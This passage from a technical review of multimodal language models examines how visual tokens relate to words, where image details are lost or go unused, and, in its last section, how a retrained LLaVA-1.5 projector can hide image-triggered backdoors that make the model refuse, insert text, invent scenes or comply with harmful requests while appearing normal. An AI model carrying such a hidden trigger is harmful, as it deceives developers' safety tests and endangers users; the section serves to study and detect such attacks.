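| | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

LLaVA improved on every task, but the classifier got worse. Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model represents the specialised attributes, even when only the projector has changed.

The results support the narrower conclusion that tuning the projector most likely put information it was already passing on into a form that the frozen backbone could use. Before any tuning, the classifier identified leaf diseases far better than LLaVA did, so the relevant information was already reaching the backbone, which failed to use it. Tuning the projector alone then doubled LLaVA's score, even though the projector can't add information about an image, because it only transforms the encoder's output. The new form needn't improve a separate classifier's accuracy. The classifier also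 underestimates what the tokens contain, since LLaVA scored higher than it did on all four tasks after both the projector and the backbone had been tuned.

Ordinary projector training may not teach much detail either. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, found that 10% to 20% of the usual 558,000 captioned images gave most of the benefit of the alignment stage. They also constructed a projector without any training. With $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ as the average patch token and the average word vector, its first layer uses

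$$W_1=V_t\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right)V_s^{\top},\qquad b_1=\mu_t-W_1\mu_s$$

The columns of $V_s$ are the directions in which patch tokens vary most, and $\sigma_s$ lists how much they vary along each. $V_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the same quantities for the rows of the input table. The formula matches the visual direction with the most variation to the text direction with the most variation, the second to the second, and so on. This matching doesn't use meaning, so nothing in the formula would place a dog's patch token near the word "dog".

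Even so, after the usual instruction stage, this starting point beat the standard one in three of seven combinations of encoder and backbone. In the other four it averaged 98% of the standard score, losing mainly on tasks that involve reading text. The projector therefore doesn't need to learn a translation during the alignment stage, at least when the backbone can adapt later. In the controlled LatentLens models the backbone couldn't adapt, so the projector had to do more of the adapting.

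Gröger and colleagues also tried matching the statistics of deeper layers, but the input table remained the best target. This need not conflict with the Mid-Layer Leap, because the formula matches only the average and spread of the vectors, while LatentLens is used to find the individual words they resemble.

*Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports that a trained projector concentrates the variation among visual tokens in fewer directions, and that an MLP does this more than a linear layer. A random projector barely changes how the variation is distributed. The paper interprets the concentration as the removal of redundant information, but this measure alone can't show whether useful details are also lost.

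### Differences between lenses and differences between models

The studies vary the model and the method of reading it at the same time, which makes their conclusions hard to compare directly.

| Study | Model | Method | Where visual tokens resemble language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | BEIT, linear layer, frozen GPT-J | input table, then neurons | inside the backbone |
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | logit lens | later layers |
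| Venhoff and colleagues | CLIP, linear layer, frozen Gemma 2 | text autoencoders | from about layer 18 of 26 |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Gemma 3 | constructed images | from layer 1 |
| Krojer and colleagues | 15 models | words in context | from the input |

The logit lens finds so little in early layers because of the lens itself. Krojer and colleagues applied all three lenses to the same models, so differences between models can't explain the gap between 24% and 68%, even if the captions inflate the higher figure. The logit lens can also mislead in late layers. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that the logit lens decoded image patches at layers 26 to 28 as commas, "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a direction associated with text in general, the same patches decoded as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

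Results also depend on what counts as a correct label. Fan and colleagues used the input-embedding lens and found the annotated object name for only about 2% of an object's tokens at the input and about 10% after layer 7. Krojer and colleagues report much higher figures for the same lens because their judge also accepted colours, related ideas and objects elsewhere in the picture. Requiring the exact name is a strict test, since one token can represent several properties. When Fan and colleagues tested objects small enough to fit in a single patch, the model recognised six of them and also gave the right colour and number for five of those.

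The choice of language model also affects the results. With the input-embedding lens, Krojer and colleagues could interpret 34% to 62% of tokens in the OLMo models but fewer than 20% in the Qwen2 models, using the same encoders and training data. The negative result of Schwettmann and colleagues may therefore be partly specific to GPT-J. Their encoder had no text training, but that isn't enough to explain the result, because DINOv2 had none either and its tokens were readable with OLMo.

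The choice of encoder affects how easily visual properties can be decoded later in the backbone. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) compared two models that differ only in the encoder and trained linear probes at several stages. With SigLIP, properties such as the number and size of objects became easier to decode as the tokens passed through the backbone, while with DINOv2 their decodability stayed flat or fell.

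The conflict between Venhoff's and Wybitul's results could come from how the backbones were trained or from the autoencoders. Gemma 3 was trained to process images, while the Gemma 2 backbone stayed frozen. But Krojer and colleagues found readable tokens at the input of a frozen OLMo with a linear projector, so these two conditions don't by themselves keep image tokens from resembling language until later layers. The autoencoders are therefore the more likely cause. Running LatentLens on the model that Venhoff and colleagues trained would test this.

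Similarity to text is weaker evidence than it appears. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the projector's output in 13 models with random vectors of the same lengths. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 points, but four standard measures of overall similarity between visual and text tokens didn't reliably distinguish the noise from real images. The backbone's MLPs push all tokens towards a few common directions, so similarity rises with depth even without image content. These measures compare whole sets of tokens, so the result doesn't undermine a lens that returns specific and fitting words. But a rising similarity score, which LatentLens also tends to show in deeper layers, isn't evidence of growing understanding.

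Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether the descriptions from LatentLens affect what a model does. One test would be to shift the tokens on the clock tower from the stored vector for "clocks" towards the one for "windows", and check whether the model's description of the tower changes accordingly.

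## Visual information lost or left unused

When a multimodal language model gets a visual detail wrong, the encoder may have failed to represent it, the projector may have dropped it, or the backbone may have received it and not used it. These failures can produce the same wrong answer but need different fixes.

### What later stages cannot recover

Let *S* be a property of the scene, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Let *E* be the vectors that the encoder passes to the projector, *V* the visual tokens and *L* the internal states of the language model. With the prompt fixed, the system computes *V* from *E* alone and *L* from *V* alone. The data-processing inequality then gives

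$$I(S;L)\;\le\;I(S;V)\;\le\;I(S;E)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(S;V)=\sum_{s,v}p(s,v)\,\log_2\frac{p(s,v)}{p(s)\,p(v)}$$

If left and right are equally common, the dog's direction carries one bit of information. The visual tokens contain the whole bit if they always determine the direction, and none of it if they have the same distribution for both directions.

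If two images produce the same visual tokens *V*, every later state is the same too, so no probe or monitor can tell the images apart, and further training of the backbone won't change that. For this to hold, *V* must include everything visual that enters the backbone, which in Qwen3-VL means the DeepStack features as well as the input tokens.

The prompt has to stay fixed because it can contain information about the scene. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) put a sentence before the image in LLaVA-OneVision's input, describing the scene as a highway at night. A score for how well the backbone's image vectors marked out the objects rose from 63.4 to 68.2. Some of that gain may have come from the sentence rather than the picture.

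Usually the tokens for two kinds of scene overlap without being identical, because photographs also differ in lighting, background and much else. Let *P* and *Q* be the distributions of visual tokens for dogs facing left and right. Their total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_v|P(v)-Q(v)|$$

If both directions are equally likely, the best possible detector picks whichever direction makes the observed tokens more probable, and its accuracy is

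$$\tfrac12\sum_v\max\big(P(v),Q(v)\big)=\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big)$$

A distance of 0.2 limits accuracy to 60%. For example, suppose the only useful trace of a dog's direction is a pattern that appears in the tokens of 60% of left-facing dogs and 40% of right-facing ones. A detector that predicts "left" when the pattern appears and "right" otherwise is correct 60% of the time, and no detector can do better from a single image. Later layers can't increase the distance, so the same limit applies to anything that relies on the backbone's output.

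### Differences that are too small or too tangled

The inequality allows a projector to lose no information, and in exact arithmetic the visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5's projector probably determine the patch tokens completely. The projector turns the 1,024 numbers of a patch token into 4,096, and a map into a larger space need not lose anything. Its first matrix keeps all patch tokens distinct if its columns are linearly independent. GELU can give the same output for two different negative inputs, but two patch tokens would have to agree in all 4,096 outputs to become indistinguishable, which should be extremely rare. The second matrix is square, so it can be inverted unless it is singular.

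When researchers report that visual information is lost, they often mean that a distinction has become too small or too tangled for the next component to use. A distinction is too small if, for example, whether a dog faces left or right shifts a token by only 0.01 along an axis on which ordinary images vary by 10. It is tangled if two entries of the token have the same sign when the dog faces left and opposite signs when it faces right. The token then determines the direction exactly, but a linear probe, which thresholds a weighted sum of the entries, can classify at most three of the four sign combinations correctly.

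Concepts can also interfere with each other because their directions in the model's activations overlap. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* extracts a direction for each visual concept in Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models. The overlap between directions correlates strongly with specific errors, and pushing activations along a direction can make a model treat a red flower as blue.

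### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for pairs of images that look different to people but have nearly the same CLIP vector. They encoded images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics with both CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2. They called a pair "CLIP-blind" if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They then inspected pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?". The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

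A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. Human participants answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, while LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP scored below. A model that gives the same answer for both images gets no credit when the right answers differ, which could explain scores below the guessing level.

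Tong and colleagues tested the encoders themselves by sorting the differences between paired images into nine patterns and having CLIP-style encoders match 15 pairs per pattern to captions. LLaVA-1.5's encoder matched 20.0% of pairs overall and none of those that differed in orientation or direction. The best encoder reached only 39.3%, and one with five billion parameters reached 33.3%. Larger models and more data helped with only two patterns, which were differences in colour and appearance and differences in the state of an object.

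LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This fits the idea that they inherit the encoder's weaknesses, but each correlation is calculated from only nine patterns. Some patterns may also be hard for a language model regardless of its encoder.

The pairs are strong evidence that CLIP represents some obvious differences weakly, but not that it erases them. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, so the difference may still be readable. The similarity is also measured on CLIP's image vector, not on the patch tokens that LLaVA-1.5 receives. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned encoders do clearly better than the originals on these pairs, so the weakness is not built into the architecture. However, results from a retrained encoder can't show what the original vectors contained.

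Tong and colleagues also retrained LLaVA with a growing share of DINOv2 features mixed into its visual input. Its MMVP score rose until that share reached 75%, but its ability to follow instructions declined. Alternating visual tokens from the two encoders improved the score without that decline. These experiments give better evidence than the correlation does that the encoder limits the system. The evidence is still somewhat circular, because the team had chosen the MMVP image pairs for being distinct in DINOv2.

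### Measuring loss in the projector

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares image representations before and after the projector in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaVA's MLP keeps all 576 tokens. Idefics2's resampler reduces 576 patch tokens to 64 visual tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL's merger reduces 576 to 144. Both of these projectors also output fewer numbers than they receive. The count falls from 663,552 to 262,144 in Idefics2 and from 737,280 to 516,096 in Qwen2.5-VL.

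One of the team's two measures compares nearest neighbours. They averaged the patch tokens of each image *x* into one vector and found the *k* images with the closest vectors. They did the same with the visual tokens and calculated how many neighbours the two lists shared:

$$R(x,k)=\frac{|N_E(x,k)\cap N_V(x,k)|}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that stay the same, so keeping two of three gives 67%. It was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL. The highest average for any model was 61.6%.

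A low ratio shows that distances between images have changed, but distances can change without any loss of information. Suppose three images lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is the nearest neighbour of the first. A projector that triples the horizontal coordinate moves the second image to (3, 0), which makes the third image the nearest neighbour of the first. Dividing the horizontal coordinate by three restores the original positions.

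When a projector changes an image's nearest neighbours, the new ones can be better. Li and colleagues took photographs from a dataset of 200 bird species and searched for others of the same species. Recall among the top five results fell from 21.8% before the projector to 17.2% after it for LLaVA, and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. It rose from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, whose neighbours changed the most. The paper's text gives LLaVA's relative loss as 41.4%, but the recall figures in its table work out to 21%.

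Their other measure comes closer to testing for loss. For each model, they trained a network *f* to reconstruct the original patch tokens $x_i$ from the visual tokens *V*, with the error for each patch defined as

$$\lVert x_i-f(V)_i\rVert^2$$

They normalised the tokens with the dataset's mean and standard deviation, so always predicting the average token would give a mean error of about 1 per entry. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. By this measure, at least 91% of the variation in LLaVA's patch tokens survives projection.

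Qwen2.5-VL's reconstruction error was 1.069 on all five image collections, no better than predicting the average would give. The reconstruction network probably learned nothing useful, since Qwen2.5-VL couldn't answer questions about an image if its projector had erased it. The network's design also affected LLaVA's error, which rose from 0.050 to 0.237 on one dataset when a transformer of 40 million parameters replaced the MLP of 27 million, although the visual tokens were the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate loss in the projector from the limits of the reconstruction network.

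To relate reconstruction error to wrong answers, they used VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind and low-vision people in which annotators have marked the region containing the answer to a question. When asked "What is the fifth number?" about one photograph, LLaVA answered "18". The fifth number was an 8, and patches showing it were among the ten with the highest reconstruction error. Across the dataset, LLaVA was less accurate when the error was high in the answer region and more accurate when it was high elsewhere. Idefics2 was less accurate when the error was high in either area, while Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship.

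Captions followed a similar pattern. On CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people, LLaVA scored 74.0 on the quarter of COCO images with the highest error and 87.0 on the quarter with the lowest. Idefics2 scored 40.8 and 66.1. Across individual images, error correlated only weakly with CIDEr score, at −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2.

These links don't show that the projector caused the mistakes, because small print and cluttered scenes may be hard both to reconstruct and to answer questions about, whatever the projector does. A direct test would restore the missing part of the tokens in the answer region and check whether the answer improves.

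### Details that reach the backbone and go unused

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision encoders with the full models built on them. They used models that connect four frozen encoders to Vicuna, and answered the same questions both by asking the full model and by reading the encoder's features directly. In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and a second has four lettered points, and the goal is to choose the letter of the corresponding point. The direct method compares the patch token at the marked point with those at the lettered points and picks the most similar, which requires no training. Only the depth task required a small trained network, which predicts distances from the features.

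The table gives accuracy for CLIP and DINOv2, with chance accuracy in brackets. The researchers also gave each full model a blank image to measure its accuracy without visual information.

| Task | CLIP alone | Full model with CLIP | Same, blank image | DINOv2 alone | Full model with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in changed light or from another angle (25%) | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
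| Same part of a similar object (25%) | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Part with the same function (25%) | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Nearer of two objects (50%) | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
| Matching art style (50%) | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Odd object out (25–33%) | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 59.8% | 31.5% |

When the encoder was CLIP, art style was the only task on which the full model scored more than three points higher with the real image than with a blank one. Fu and colleagues found similar gaps in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders had been trained together with the rest of the system.

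The comparison favours the encoder because the direct method receives the coordinates of the points, while the full model has to find the dots and letters in the picture and connect them with the question. Fu and colleagues tried to close this gap by adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and fitting them on 1,000 examples, but this helped only slightly.

They then trained the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples per task, with 16.7 million trainable parameters in each case. Training the language model helped most on nearly every task. As on RIO-Bench, any improvement that came from the image must have used information already in the visual tokens. Some of the gain may have come from the answer format instead. Training also reduced the model's preference for certain answer letters on the task with changed light and angles, where the total variation distance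 between its mix of letters and the correct mix fell from 0.494 to 0.121.

The same mismatch appears in newer models. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) used images in which an object's size or height in the picture wrongly suggests that it is closer. The models' answers shifted towards the misleading cue, but the correct depth order could be decoded from the two objects' tokens even when the answer was wrong. Strengthening this signal in the tokens could correct answers without retraining.

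In *CueClash* (2026), a linear probe on the visual tokens entering the backbone of Qwen3-VL-4B explained 86% of the variation in depth. When the larger Qwen3-VL-8B was asked to draw maps of scenes, it drew depth in the wrong direction in 98% of 296 maps, with a median rank correlation of −0.89 with the true order. A strong negative correlation requires information about the order, so on this task depth information apparently reached the output, but the model reversed it.

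*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that language affects which visual details go unused. It argues that models do best when they can link the target to a clear concept in language, and struggle to match regions or shapes that have no obvious name. Most of Fu and colleagues' tasks involve targets that are hard to name. For example, a point on a wall may be easy to match by its patch token but hard to describe in words.

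### Why the backbone fails to use them

One possible reason is that useful representations form too late. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three models on five tasks, each with an image version and a text version, such as counting objects in a picture or words in a list. For each version, they identified a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance. The two circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. The parts that process the question and produce the answer could largely be swapped between circuits, but swapping the parts that process the image or the list reduced performance to the level obtained with random components.

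The image tokens grew more similar to the tokens of the matching text in deeper layers, but much of the increase came after tokens later in the sequence had collected information from the image tokens. The team therefore copied the image tokens' states from a late layer into an earlier one and ran the model again. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between the image and text tasks. The procedure added no information about the image, because the copied states came from the same image tokens.

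Some of the gain could come from extra computation, since the copied tokens pass through some layers twice. The same procedure on text prompts gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases, so extra computation probably doesn't explain all of it. The researchers also chose the best combination of layers for each case, which may overstate the benefit.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues describe recalling a fact from an image as a two-step process in which the model recognises the person or landmark and then retrieves the fact. If recognition finishes too deep in the network, recall could suffer because the layers that normally retrieve facts have already run. But the copying procedure raised accuracy on fact questions by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, so late recognition may only partly explain why the model gets them wrong.

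Liu, Kamath and colleagues examined what information later tokens can get from image tokens. In an attention layer, each image token has a key, which affects how much attention it receives, and a value, which holds the content that attention copies. When the image comes before the question, neither depends on the question. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the best values did better than the projector's output on all six tasks tested. On matching object parts, for example, they scored 46.1, compared with 36.9 for the projector's output. The backbone can't have added information about the image, but it evidently made some of the existing information easier to extract. The comparison favours the backbone somewhat, because the team chose the best values from all heads and layers.

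The original SigLIP encoder also outperformed the projector's output on all six tasks. Liu, Kamath and colleagues attribute this to LLaVA-OneVision's further training of the encoder. But they measured the trained encoder's output only after it had passed through the projector, so the projector could have caused some or all of the difference.

To estimate how much information goes unused, they answered questions directly from the values and compared the results with the model's answers.

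| Task | Model right | Values right, model wrong | Values wrong, model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts | 36.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Art style | 53.8% | 33.3% | 6.0% |
| Visual similarity | 79.3% | 18.5% | 6.7% |

On art style, the values gave the right answer to 81.1% of all questions and 72% of those the model got wrong. On matching object parts, they gave the right answer to only 12% of the questions the model got wrong. Unused information can therefore explain most of the model's errors on art style but few of its errors on matching object parts.

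Some of the backbone's image vectors can also reduce accuracy. In LLaVA-OneVision, some keys are almost the same for every image. When the team stopped text tokens from attending to these keys in the last ten layers, the score on POPE, a test of whether named objects are present, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking such keys in the early layers lowered it to 65.1. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also improved accuracy without training, by masking the image to highlight the regions that deep layers attend to.

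### Telling the failures apart

Probes at each stage can narrow down where a failure occurs:

1. Choose one property and collect pairs of images that differ in it and as little else as possible. Check how often the model answers correctly with a blank image.
2. Train probes of the same design on the patch tokens and on the visual tokens. Keep the tokens' positions, and try a small nonlinear probe if a linear one fails.
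3. Train control probes on shuffled labels to see how much a probe can learn without a real signal.
4. Test the probes on new images, and report results separately for images that the full model gets wrong.
5. Repeat the test on the last token of the prompt, at several backbone layers. A probe that succeeds only on the visual tokens suggests that the text tokens never collected the detail.

| Probe on patch tokens | Probe on visual tokens | Model's answer | Most likely explanation |
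|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | wrong | the encoder lost or obscured the detail |
| succeeds | fails | wrong | the projector lost or obscured it |
| succeeds | succeeds | wrong | the backbone did not use it |
| fails | fails | right | the probe was too weak |

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran linear probes of this kind in *Response Wide Shut?*, with shuffled labels as a control. Their results for LLaVA-1.5 7B include examples of the last two rows.

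| Task | Guessing | Probe on encoder output | Probe on projector output | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 6.6% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 6.6% | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

For dogs and birds, nearly all the loss of accuracy occurs after the projector. The backbone may lack the link between a breed's appearance and its name. The probe learns this link from labelled examples. Only 0.17% of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data concerns dog breeds. Yu and Lee could read the breed from the last token of the prompt, so information about the breed does reach tokens beyond the visual ones.

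On the position task, the model did better than either probe, and the 13B version reached 74.0%. The encoder's output must therefore contain more about position than the probe could read. The probe probably missed it because Chandhok and colleagues averaged all patch tokens into one vector before training, which blurs where each object is. They conclude instead that the encoder loses the information and that the backbone's training makes up for some of the loss. By the data-processing inequality, the backbone could do that only by guessing the answer from the question, and Vicuna scored just 25.6% without the image.

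A failed probe late in the backbone is also weak evidence that visual information has been lost. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026), the error of a linear depth probe on Qwen3-VL rose from 0.074 at the first layer to 0.907 at the last. By then, the text tokens may already contain the necessary visual information, and the image tokens' final states no longer affect the answer.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Testing for use requires an intervention like Zou and Marttinen's. The probe may also rely on something that accompanies the property rather than the property itself. In *CueClash*, a baseline with no access to the model's activations was right on 65.2% of the items.

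Training only the backbone, as Fu and colleagues did in one of their runs, is a more demanding test of whether visual information has been lost than training a small probe. If the model still fails on new images, the information is more likely to have been lost, but the failure does not prove it, because more examples or a different training method might succeed.

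## Backdoors and adversarial changes in the encoder and projector

The language backbone computes its answer from the prompt and the visual tokens, so an attacker who can change the visual tokens can change the answer without modifying the backbone. The attacker can do this by altering the weights of the encoder or projector, or by altering only the pixels of an image. In both cases the backbone's weights still match the published ones, so checking them would not reveal the attack.

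Altered weights can hide a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Write *E* for the encoder, *P* for the original projector, *L* for the backbone and *q* for the prompt. A backdoored projector *P′* leads to normal answers on an ordinary image *x*, but to an attacker's chosen answer *y* on the same image with the trigger, $x_t$:

$$L\big(P'(E(x)),q\big)\approx L\big(P(E(x)),q\big),\qquad L\big(P'(E(x_t)),q\big)=y$$

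LLaVA-1.5's projector processes each patch token separately, so it can't combine information from across the image to detect a trigger. A backdoor in the projector can still work because the encoder already produces different patch tokens when the trigger is present. The projector only needs to convert that difference into one that changes the backbone's output.

### Retraining only LLaVA-1.5's projector

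*ProjLens*, an interpretability study from April 2026, built four such projectors for LLaVA-1.5 7B and investigated how they worked. It froze the encoder and the backbone and retrained only the projector, on data that included triggered images. The triggers ranged from a small mark to a change in the style of the whole picture. The table shows how often each hidden behaviour appeared and how well the system performed on ordinary images. With the original projector, the system scored 80.2% on POPE, the test of object presence.

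| Hidden behaviour | Share of triggered images | Task score on ordinary images, original → retrained | POPE, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | 91.8% | 57.9% → 66.7% correct | 80.9% |
| Adding a fixed sentence to the caption | 98.3% | 0.24 → 0.92 CIDEr | 79.2% |
| Describing a scene that isn't there | 97.0% | 0.80 → 0.95 CIDEr | 82.2% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 82.0% | 25.0% → 99.2% harmless | 62.5% |

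The first three systems would look normal in most tests, and they improved on the task in their training data. The fourth would look safer than before to a developer who tested it only on ordinary images, because on those images retraining made LLaVA far more likely to give a harmless answer to a harmful request. Retraining also reduced its general ability. Besides the fall on POPE, its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, dropped from 24.3% to 17.7%.

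The researchers also looked for traces of the backdoors on ordinary images, using the average probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the attacker's answer:

$$P_{\mathrm{bkd}}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x,q)\right)$$

For the refusal backdoor, the geometric mean of the refusal sentence's token probabilities rose from 13.3% to 50.9% on images without a trigger. The researchers interpret the rise as a latent bias towards the hidden behaviour, but this measure makes the risk look larger than it is. A 25-token sentence would score 52% if its first token had a probability of one in a million and each of the others had a probability of 90%, although the model would almost never start that sentence. The rise may mostly show that the model has learned how the refusal sentence continues.

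### What the retrained projectors contain

To test whether the visual tokens contain information about the trigger, the researchers averaged each image's visual tokens and trained a small nonlinear probe on the averages to tell triggered images from ordinary ones. Its F1 score was 98% for the harmful-request backdoor, 86% for refusal, 82% for the added sentence and 71% for the false scene. The researchers also tried two weaker triggers. The smaller one produced the hidden behaviour in only 1.5% of cases, and the probe scored 19% on it. The fainter one produced the behaviour in 7.7% of cases, and the probe scored 56%.

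*ProjLens* concludes that a backdoor succeeds only if the projector learns to separate triggered images from ordinary ones. But the probe was run only on the output of retrained projectors, so the experiment can't show that retraining created the separation. An original projector might well separate an oil painting from a photograph too. Both the probe and the backdoor could also fail on a faint trigger simply because the frozen encoder barely registers it. Another limit is that the probe's score for the false scene corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. Averaging 576 tokens probably blurs a small mark that the backbone can still detect in individual tokens.

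Next, the researchers looked for neurons that respond only to the trigger. They measured each of the projector's 4,096 hidden units on ordinary and triggered images, recording its average activation and how often its activation was positive. For the refusal backdoor, the two distributions almost coincide, and no group of units responds only to triggered images. This is stronger evidence against a large group than a small one, since ten units are only 0.24% of the total and could go unnoticed in a plot of all 4,096.

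The weights gave clearer results. For each of the projector's two matrices, the researchers subtracted the original weights from the retrained ones and split the difference into components by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W=W'-W=\sum_i s_i\,a_i\,b_i^{\top}$$

Each component adds $a_i$ to the output in proportion to how far the input vector points along $b_i$, scaled by the strength $s_i$. If a backdoor were the main change from retraining, one might expect a few components to dominate. In the second matrix, the strongest component accounts for less than half of the variation in the harmful-request case and only about 20% in the others.

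Even so, removing a few components strongly affected some of the backdoors. The table gives scores on triggered images before and after the researchers subtracted the two strongest components from one of the matrices. The last column gives the retrained system's score on ordinary images for comparison.

| Hidden behaviour and measure | Nothing removed | First matrix | Second matrix | Ordinary images |
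|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, correct answers | 6.0% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Added sentence, CIDEr | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| False scene, CIDEr | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Harmful requests, harmless answers | 29–30% | 81.1% | 52.2% | 99.2% |

Removal almost completely undid the refusal backdoor. It also worked well for harmful requests, where subtracting only the strongest component of the first matrix raised the share of harmless answers to 86.9%. That component takes 5,121 numbers to describe, compared with about 4.2 million for the whole matrix. Removal only partly suppressed the false scene, and it hardly changed the caption scores for the added sentence.

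The researchers compared the retrained projector with the original LLaVA projector, so the weight difference contains everything learned during retraining, including the ordinary task. This probably explains why the difference looks spread out even though a few components matter so much for the backdoor. It also makes the removal results harder to interpret, since subtracting components can erase useful learning along with the hidden behaviour. For the added sentence, the original projector scored only 0.24, so a low score after removal could mean that the sentence is still there or that the captions have lost what they gained from retraining. The results for harmful requests are better evidence of a selective effect. Restoring the original projector would leave harmless answers at about 25% on ordinary images, so the 86.9% can't come from undoing all the retraining.

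In the reverse test, the researchers added components of the weight change to the original projector. The strongest component alone produced no refusals, but the three strongest from both matrices produced refusals on 75.4% of triggered images, so a small part of the weight change is enough to recreate most of this backdoor.

### A shared shift in the visual tokens

To explain how a trigger activates the backdoor, the researchers compared the outputs of the two projectors. With $x_j$ as the encoder's vector for patch *j*, retraining shifts the visual token by

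$$\Delta_j=P'(x_j)-P(x_j)$$

They collected the 576 shifts for one image in a matrix and decomposed it in the same way as the weights. Here, unlike in the weights, one component stands out. It moves all the tokens along a single direction *v*, each by its own amount $m_j$, so that

$$\Delta_j=m_j\,v+\text{smaller terms}$$

The direction is nearly the same from image to image. Between ordinary and triggered images, its average cosine similarity was 0.92 for the refusal backdoor and above 0.99 for the other three. The pattern of amounts across the patches varies much more, with similarities between 0.35 and 0.45. What predicts the amount is the length of the encoder's vector. The correlation between $m_j$ and the norm $\lVert x_j\rVert$ was above 0.95, which suggests

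$$\Delta_j\approx(\alpha+\beta\,\lVert x_j\rVert)\,v$$

with constants α and β for a given image. For the refusal backdoor, the researchers also read *v* with the logit lens. The top vocabulary items included "I", "m", "given" and "nor". All but "nor" occur in the refusal sentence, which begins with "I'm sorry".

*ProjLens* proposes the Trojan Projection Hypothesis, in which the retrained projector pushes every visual token of every image towards the hidden behaviour. A trigger changes the norms of some encoder vectors, and therefore how far their tokens move, which makes the backbone switch to the attacker's answer. On ordinary images the push is too weak to cause this switch, though it may still make the attacker's answer more probable.

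The formula for the weights shows why the middle step may not be specific to backdoors. Suppose retraining adds one dominant component to a linear projector. The shift is then

$$\Delta_j=s\,(b\cdot x_j)\,a=s\,\lVert x_j\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\cos\theta_j\;a$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between $x_j$ and *b*. If this angle is similar for most patches, all tokens move along *a* by an amount proportional to their norm, whatever the projector was learning. LLaVA's projector isn't linear, but harmless retraining could plausibly leave the same pattern. Repeating the analysis on a projector retrained without triggered images would settle this.

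The correlation may also be weak evidence about most of the tokens, because the encoder's few high-norm patch tokens can dominate it. If 571 tokens had norms around 15 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and their shifts had the same standard deviation but were independent of the norms, five more tokens with norm and shift both at 100 would produce a correlation of 0.97.

The lens reading is better evidence that the shared direction is related to refusal, because learning to answer questions about photographs gives no obvious reason for those words to appear. The evidence linking norms to behaviour is only correlational, since the researchers didn't change the norms and observe the effect on the answer. A direct test would rescale the vectors of a triggered image to the norms they have without the trigger and check whether the refusal disappears. Ordinary photographs also differ in their norms,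 so if norms alone set off the backdoor, some ordinary photographs should set it off by accident. The smaller terms in the shift, or the visible trigger itself, may help the backbone distinguish triggered images from ordinary ones.

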